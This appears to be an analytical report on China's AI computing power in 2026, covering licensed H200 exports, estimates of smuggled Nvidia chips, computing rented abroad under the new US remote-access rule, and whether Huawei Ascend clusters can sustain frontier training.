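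In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyers had compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) explains.

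The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026) made the licensing records public on 19 November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips across 21 applications, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them. The records mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped".

The figure also includes AMD chips. EconoTimes lists 300,000 of them, in equal parts for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the internet companies DiDi and Kuaishou, so at most about 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's. It lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

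Chinese buyers also needed permission from Beijing. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and it wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

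On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress of "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

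Nvidia's August forecast included no revenue from data-centre chips in China, but the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang as chief executive on an interim basis, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

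Nvidia did not publish how many chips the $2.4 billion covers. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be 69,000 to 96,000 chips, so the next table uses 80,000.

| Stage | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD ask to sell | by 11 May 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Washington approves | by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing is reportedly willing to admit | July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Nvidia sells | August to October 2026 | about 80,000 |
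| Several large internet companies receive | by early November 2026 | about 10,000 each |

A Reuters report of 6 November does not fit this table. Two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting import approval. If Nvidia had sold them all for $2.4 billion, each would have sold for $4,000, less than a sixth of a normal price. The number also exceeds everything BIS had approved for Nvidia by May, although BIS approved more buyers later. Nvidia might still own most of the chips, in which case they would not appear in its revenue, or the sources might have confused orders with chips in storage. Until better evidence appears, a count of working chips should leave out the 600,000.

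Some of the 80,000 may also be in Hong Kong. If "several" companies means three to five, between 30,000 and 50,000 H200s had reached the large internet companies on the mainland by early November.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than the entire legal stock. That figure is the median, and the 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

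Epoch AI began with a list of alleged cases covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of the total. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages imply that at least half of the servers went there. The other case rests on press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It seems to have imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites, or 111,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the smaller cases involve a few thousand chips. A plea deal in one of them, the Hao Global case, covers 1,776 H100s.

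Some alleged chips never reached China, and some smuggling never came to light. Epoch AI corrects for both:

*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light*

Nearly all the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate comes from the detection rate, the unknown share of smuggling that came to light. In a rough version of the calculation, if three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and a fifth of the reporting was wrong, about 153,000 H100-equivalents remain. The true total is then 610,000 if a quarter of all smuggling came to light, 190,000 if 80 per cent did, and 1.5 million if 10 per cent did. Epoch AI's full calculation from these cases gives 530,000, with a similar range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based its median detection rate of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax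 evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI's other approach starts from the Chinese grey market, where journalists found dozens of sellers with orders ranging from a few chips to thousands. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the 2024 total to 146,000. Over both years, this approach gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

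To combine the two approaches, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. It then averaged the draws from both approaches, giving more weight to the one based on alleged cases. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one approach is often offset by a low draw from the other. But the two approaches rely on some of the same cases and press reports, so they could be wrong in the same direction, and the published range is probably too narrow.

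Other estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The first row comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

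Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ mainly in which types of chip they assume were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s. A single new case can also change such estimates substantially, as when ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public.

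Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Not every server contains AI chips, and two countries' customs records often differ for goods shipped through a third. Even so, the gap makes it less likely that the true total is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

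Epoch AI's estimate runs only to the end of 2025. Since then, prosecutors have disrupted several large smuggling operations, and prices on the unofficial market have risen. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, three times as much as a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. Prices could have risen because supply fell or because demand grew, so they are not enough to determine how many chips arrived in 2026.

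### The total stock

| Part of the stock | Counted up to | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases before the bans | early 2026 | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Licensed H200s | October 2026 | 80,000 | 30,000–96,000 |
| Smuggled chips | end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| All | | 1.2 million | about 0.8–2.1 million |

The range for the total assumes that the errors in the three parts are independent, and nearly all of the range comes from uncertainty about smuggling. Using ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate instead of Epoch AI's would give a total of about one million. The stock is larger than Huawei's estimated output for 2026, but it took six years to build up.

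Published totals for China often leave out some of the Nvidia chips there. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, excludes smuggled chips. It counts a chip when the maker records the sale, which can be months before a data centre switches it on.

ChinaTalk puts all Chinese computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including 904,000 from domestic chips and about a million rented abroad. Its companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also reaches 2.8 million, by estimating the computing work that Chinese models do. The two figures agree only because the article assumes that the whole fleet runs at 20 per cent utilisation. The work would need about 558,000 H100-equivalents at full utilisation, and at 40 per cent the total would be 1.4 million.

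A reader responding to ChinaTalk's count cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for FP16, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China is close, at 1.8 million H100 equivalents, though a government survey might miss smuggled chips or include older hardware.

Weaker chips may add to the stock in 2027. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and are worth over $35 billion at list price. McGuire estimates that the most powerful chip the rules permit is about a ninth as powerful as an H200. At that limit, three million cards would add about 330,000 H100-equivalents. But Reuters reported orders, not deliveries, and graphics cards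 usually lack the fast links between chips that large training runs need.

### How long the chips stay useful

None of these totals subtracts chips that have failed. If 5 per cent failed each year, about 395,000 of the 463,000 H100-equivalents from early legal purchases would still work at the end of 2026, and the whole stock would fall from 1.2 million to 1.1 million. At 10 per cent a year, about 335,000 of the early purchases would still work, and the whole stock would fall to just under one million. Both failure rates are assumptions. Smuggled chips may fare worse because Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

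Old chips can last for years. In November 2025 Nvidia told investors that cloud companies were fully using their Ampere chips, the generation that began with the A100 in 2020. Nvidia benefits from presenting its hardware as durable, but customers would not run chips that cost more in electricity than they brought in as revenue.

For frontier training, age matters more than failures because the largest runs grow about 4.2-fold a year. Suppose a cluster can complete the largest run of the day in three months. A year later, the largest run would take the same cluster over a year, and after two years more than four. In general:

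*years until a cluster is worth half as much = ln 2 ÷ (ln 4.2 − ln(1 − yearly failure rate))*

The result is 5.8 months with no failures and 5.4 months if 10 per cent of chips fail each year. A laboratory can therefore nearly ignore failures when it plans frontier runs, but it has to keep buying chips. Old chips remain useful for experiments, smaller models and inference. The H20 has fast memory, so it may remain useful for inference long after laboratories stop training on it.

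### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who wrote the CNAS estimate with Tim Fist, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 per cent to come from legal H200s and 25 per cent from Huawei's domestic production. He expected the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign foundries made for Chinese firms acting through proxies.

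The next table counts a B300 as 2.3 H100s and compares the forecast with the estimates for 2026.

| Source | Forecast (H100-equivalents) | Later estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 440,000 | 80,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 180,000 | 760,000–880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 110,000 | unknown |
| Total | 740,000 | at least 840,000 |

Grunewald's forecast of the total was good only because two large errors cancelled out. He expected more than five times as many H200s as Nvidia delivered, and less than a quarter of the actual number of Ascends. The HBM shortage he expected did limit Huawei, but the foreign stockpile and the 950PR's slower memory eased it.

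The H200 forecast was wrong because the Chinese government admitted only a few of the chips. Washington had approved enough to meet the forecast, and Chinese companies wanted them. Deliveries required an American licence, a Chinese import permit and a willing seller. If each had independently been 70 per cent likely, the chance of all three would have been 34 per cent.

The H200 is a strong training chip with mature software, whereas half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which are less suited to training. Chinese laboratories therefore fared worse in training capacity in 2026 than a comparison of the totals suggests.

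### The dispute over selling chips to China

Huang argued for years that American companies should sell to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Supporters of sales reason that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, depriving Huawei of customers, revenue and the experience it needs to improve its own chips. If Huawei is about to catch up anyway, a ban shuts American companies out of a market that Huang put at $50 billion a year, with little benefit to the United States.

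McGuire opposes chip sales to China because the country is short of computing power. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus was in late 2025.

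There is little evidence so far that Nvidia's sales to China slow Huawei. Huawei's Ascend shipments grew by more than half from 2024 to 2025, while Chinese companies also bought 1.5 million H20s. In 2026 Huawei could not meet demand even after raising its prices. An H200 replaces an Ascend only if Huawei is left with an Ascend that it would otherwise have sold. As long as the supply of memory and logic dies limits Huawei's output, nearly every imported chip adds to China's total.

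Nvidia's sales in China could still hurt Huawei over a longer period. Without Nvidia chips, customers pay more for Huawei's Ascend chips and adapt their software to them, and Huawei can spend the extra money on expansion. But Beijing can prevent that harm. Its reported plan was to admit H200s for training and steer inference to Chinese chips. That would have kept laboratories dependent on Nvidia for training but given Huawei a protected market for inference.

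McGuire's arithmetic holds up better. Epoch AI forecasts about a million H100-equivalents or fewer for Huawei in both 2026 and 2028. Even with a fifth or a quarter added for other designers, plus some chips with slower memory, the total for each year is well below three million. Three million was also not an exaggerated figure for demand, since Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million.

But the large influx of chips he warned about did not arrive. Nvidia sold roughly 80,000 H200s, equal to about a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output. They matter more for FP8 training, where they add about a quarter to the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips, excluding the 950PRs.

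McGuire also called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The events of 2026 count against this, because Washington offered the much stronger H200 and Beijing restricted that too, even though Chinese companies were willing to pay three times the earlier price. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells, but a plan to reserve demand for Chinese chipmakers explains its behaviour at least as well.

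Supporters of limited sales face a problem because Nvidia cannot keep Chinese developers dependent on its chips without selling enough to remove much of the shortage that the controls created. Eighty thousand chips would be too few, and three million would roughly quadruple the computing power that China gains from Huawei in a year. Even the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May would have matched Huawei's output for 2026.

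Sales could also resume. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the existing chip restrictions were sufficient (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Nvidia said it had stopped shipping despite its approvals. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, the foreign stock on the mainland would grow by half.

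## Counting the computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A developer in Beijing, for example, can send its code and training data to a data centre in Malaysia, train the model there and download the weights. ChinaTalk counts about a million H100-equivalents rented this way, or 36 per cent of all the computing power Chinese firms can use. A US rule has restricted these rentals since 19 November 2026.

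### Why renting was lawful and buying was not

US export law mainly covers goods, software and technology. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that the law does not cover selling computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Singapore could therefore rent H100s to a Chinese company, although nobody could ship the same chips to China without a licence.

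Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not freely buy an H100, but it could rent one from a local firm.

In 2025 some exporters began to doubt that this restriction still applied. The Biden administration had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued that January, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that the 2023 restriction remained in force (Wise, Leonard and Young, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). BIS also said that the statement did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their existing chips. The statement therefore made new purchases harder without taking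 away computing power already in use, and renting stayed lawful.

### Who rents, and how much

Press reports name Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that train models in South-East Asia. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Start-ups also rent computing power abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

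BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced the rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes. Company budgets allow a rough check on ChinaTalk's figure of one million. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews. At a recent market price of $7.19 an hour, that would rent about 67,000 B300s for a year, or roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent overseas. If ByteDance matched Tencent, the three would rent at least 450,000 H100-equivalents, excluding start-ups. Long contracts tend to cost less than the market price, so the same money could rent more. A million is plausible, but the true figure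 could easily be half or twice that.

Rented chips probably do a larger share of frontier training than of computing overall, because many of the chips inside China are H20s and Ascends that are better suited to inference. Moonshot gives some indication of the share. The company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. If each release needs a fixed amount of computing:

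*rented share = 1 − (months of computing now ÷ months of computing without rented chips)*

If computing takes up the whole interval, the rented share is 1 − 6/12, or half. If two of the six months go to work that needs few chips, it is 1 − 4/10, or three fifths. Moonshot may depend on rentals more than other laboratories do, so a reasonable guess for Chinese frontier training as a whole is a third to three fifths.

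One supplier, Megaspeed, may account for much of the rented total. The Singapore company, which appears in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a figure of more than $7 billion for related chip sales to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $12 billion would buy about 680,000 H100-equivalents and $7 billion about 400,000.

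Megaspeed may not have received all of those chips, and some may have gone to China. Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips already includes part of the 111,000 H100-equivalents missing from Megaspeed's sites, so adding Megaspeed's full purchases to the rented total would count that part twice.

### What the November rule requires

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, but its legal mechanism is still a control on chips. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain customers. These are customers whose headquarters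 or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access, so renting through an intermediary does not avoid it. BIS decides on applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 points on the performance score that BIS has used since 2022, as Morrison Foerster explain. An H100 scores about 15,830:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s*

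The same limit allows about 330 B200s, or 86 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which is little more than one 72-chip rack. In three months of FP8 training at 30 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the run in Blablová and Rahman's example, so a laboratory can't train a frontier model within the limit.

Splitting the work between sites does little to avoid the need for a licence, because data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A company would need about 130 separate sites to rent 100,000 H100s without a licence, and it couldn't link them to train one model. Inference is easier to split because each site can answer its own users, provided the company doesn't connect the sites to share the load.

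A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, even when its current operator was not involved in the original purchase. The requirement also applies to chips built into foreign-made servers.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from them, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The exemption applies only to the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor would still come under the data-centre provision if it rented large clusters to Alibaba.

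Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt from the data-centre provision. ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, could benefit a lot. The exemption will be hard to police, because chips used to run a recommender can later be switched to training a language model.

### What takes effect when

The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026. The 90-day period that some reports mention applies to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold. For chip sales, only some shipments already on their way get extra time, and they get 30 days. Johnson says the 90-day period also covers companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the rule's text doesn't support that.

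| Situation | When the licence requirement applies |
|---|---|
| New chips for a data centre that will serve Chinese firms above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre that begins such service after publication | 19 November 2026 |
| New chips for the five named countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Qualifying shipments already on their way | after a 30-day grace period, which ends on 19 December 2026 |
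| A data centre that already provided such service before publication | licence needed by 17 February 2027 |

The rule also applies to existing rental contracts. The provider can keep serving its Chinese customers until 17 February, but must then have a licence or "face future export restrictions". A provider that needs new Nvidia chips every year has a strong reason to comply, while one that doesn't plan to expand has less to lose, at least until its chips become outdated.

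Providers may also face questions about earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of those deployments as "significant but contestable". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold could still change.

### How Chinese firms have responded

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the US rule on data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Alibaba told investors that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans outside China, as Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Tencent's president,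 Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that by early December, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were also redirecting money. None of them had settled on an amount, because they didn't know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs. But TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers since the rule tightened the conditions for foundries.

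The new money will buy less computing power than the same sum spent on Nvidia's B300s. At the recent price of $37,000, half of Tencent's planned $4.2 billion would buy about 57,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than a sixth of the number Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. For each dollar, Tencent would get about a quarter of the FP8 speed it would get from a B300 bought at $40,000.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The rule is unlikely to have caused the delay, since it took effect late in the month and let existing rentals continue. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push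 the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

### What domestic chips would have to replace

If renting ended completely, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China would have to do the work of 2.8 million, or 56 per cent more. Adding all 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese designers made in 2026 would reduce the increase to about 35 per cent, if the rented stock had not grown. If Chinese-made chips alone had to replace the rented computing power, the 904,000 H100-equivalents of them in ChinaTalk's count would have to more than double.

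The next table shows what it would take to replace the rented chips with Ascend 950DTs. It assumes 96 GB of memory per chip.

| Share of rented power lost | H100-equivalents to replace | Ascend 950DTs | Share of all Chinese designers' 2026 output | HBM needed (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 250,000 | 500,000 | 23% | 48 |
| Half | 500,000 | 990,000 | 45% | 95 |
| All | 1 million | 2 million | 91% | 190 |

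Memory would be the main obstacle to replacing all the computing power rented abroad. If CXMT expanded on schedule, Huawei would get about 79 million GB of Chinese HBM in 2027, and full replacement would take more than two years' supply at that rate. The logic dies for two million 950DTs would require only about 8,000 wafers a month for a year, well within SMIC's forecast capacity.

For training, the comparison is worse than the table's 91 per cent suggests. Without the 950PRs, Huawei's 2026 output amounts to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 330,000 for a laboratory that trains in FP8. Replacing a million H100-equivalents would take two years of that output, or three if the laboratory trains in FP8, and would leave nothing for growth or inference.

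These figures are an upper limit on the computing power Chinese firms could lose under the rule. BIS may license some rentals, and the use of rented chips for recommender systems may continue. Firms also use some rented chips for inference, which they could move to 950PRs or H20s.

### Signs that the rule is failing

The earliest evidence will be BIS's licensing decisions. If BIS approves most of the applications from existing providers, Chinese firms will keep legal access to most of the chips they rent. Company spending should also change early. If Tencent and Alibaba move money back to Nvidia hardware abroad after 17 February without obtaining licences, they probably expect weak enforcement.

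Rental prices are a less certain guide. The market price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent within weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, and The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both are consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though the price fall could have other causes. If Asian data centres stayed full without finding new customers, hidden Chinese demand would be a likely explanation.

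Evasion could also show up in trade data and customer lists. Nvidia shipments might shift to countries outside the licence requirement, where the data-centre provision still applies but depends on what the seller knows about the final customer. Other warning signs would be new rental companies with unclear owners, many customers renting just under 758 H100s, and recommender systems that seem to need far more chips than before. Grey-market prices in China could also be informative, because companies that lose rented chips may try to buy smuggled ones.

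Model releases will take longer to interpret. On Moonshot's usual schedule, Kimi K4 would come out around the start of 2027, but Cornelißen expects it in mid-2027 if the company loses all its computing power abroad. A release on schedule would be only weak evidence that Moonshot was still renting abroad, since it could have trained K4 before the February deadline. The evidence would be much stronger if Moonshot then released a larger model six months later without a big new cluster in China.

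## Checking that large training runs work on Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend chips can replace rented Nvidia hardware for frontier training only if tens of thousands of them can work together on one model for weeks. Peak speed is a poor guide to whether they can, because a cluster that is fast enough in theory may spend most of its time waiting for data, or break down so often that the run never finishes.

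### What a long run demands

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers split the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of each layer between chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and data parallelism trains many copies of the model on different text. Most large Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so it uses a fraction of the model's parameters, called the active parameters. Expert parallelism spreads the experts over many chips, so each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back.

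The chips exchange results throughout each training step, so one slow machine can delay thousands of others. Breakdowns are routine at this scale. If each of 50,000 chips fails once in five years on average, one of them fails about every 53 minutes. Developers save the state of the run at regular intervals. After a failure, they replace the faulty part, reload the last saved state and lose the work done since. A run's total FLOP therefore depends on its productive time, which can be much shorter than its total duration.

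Developers often report utilisation for periods when everything works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent utilisation for pre-training on Nvidia's B300s in steady operation, and 18 per cent when the average includes the slow start after each restart. Neither figure counts downtime. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat-Flash model in 2025 on 20 trillion tokens in 30 days. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) puts the cluster's availability at 98.48 per cent, which offers one yardstick for downtime.

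### Pre-training and post-training

"Trained on Huawei chips" can refer to pre-training or post-training. In pre-training, a model starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then adapts the model, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones.

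Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) point out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that generating these answers resembles inference. Separate groups of chips can do this work independently, and a failure stops only one group. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters is harder because the whole cluster has to synchronise at every step, as in pre-training.

A laboratory could pre-train a model on Nvidia chips, use Ascends only for reinforcement learning, and still truthfully say it trained the model on Ascends.

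### Huawei's supernodes and Nvidia's racks

Huawei and Nvidia both join chips into groups with very fast links and connect the groups through a slower network. Huawei's groups, called supernodes or SuperPoDs, are much larger than Nvidia's. The figures below come from Epoch AI.

| System | Chips in the group | Link speed per chip, each way (TB/s) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.4 | shipping |
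| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

In an NVL72 rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, to any other chips in the rack. The CloudMatrix 384 can do the same across 16 racks, at a lower speed, by using optical links between racks. Huawei can't extend this to the 8,192 chips of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so it connects them in levels. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but data for distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

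Huawei's 1 TB/s figure is therefore the rate at which one chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei does not publish two other figures that would help predict training speed: bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between two halves of the system, and pairwise bandwidth, the speed between two given chips.

How fast do the links need to be? *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 model, gives a formula for expert traffic. When a token visits an expert, the chip performs *6hd* operations and the network carries *3h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and *d* is the width of the expert. The chip can hide the transfer behind its arithmetic if:

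*peak FLOP per second ÷ link bytes per second ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d*

For V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, the limit is 6,144 FLOP per byte.

| Chip and link | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT in an Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at best | 1,000 |
| Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix 384 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia B300 in its rack | 5,000 |
| Nvidia B300 between racks | 45,000 |

By this measure, Huawei's links inside a supernode are more than fast enough, partly because its chips are slow and so need less data. The 910C lacks FP8 hardware, and if it sends everything in 16-bit format as a result, its limit drops to about 4,600, still more than twice what it needs. A supernode can also hold the experts of a very large model, which might not fit in one Nvidia rack.

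The advantage ends outside the supernode. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei and Zhejiang University, puts the bandwidth between supernodes at roughly a tenth of the bandwidth inside one, which would raise the 910C's ratio to about 20,000. A run on 50,000 chips spans many supernodes, so its software has to keep most of the traffic inside each one.

### CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA

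Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, a collection of software that developers have refined since 2007. Huawei first released its equivalent, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), in 2018. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes CANN's parts, which include a library of kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip), a compiler, and HCCL, the library that handles communication between chips. Another component connects CANN to PyTorch, the framework in which most developers write their models.

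To move *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, to Ascend, developers added one line of code that redirects every CUDA command to Huawei's software. They still had to deal with missing operations, kernels that expected their inputs in a different form, and less memory per device.

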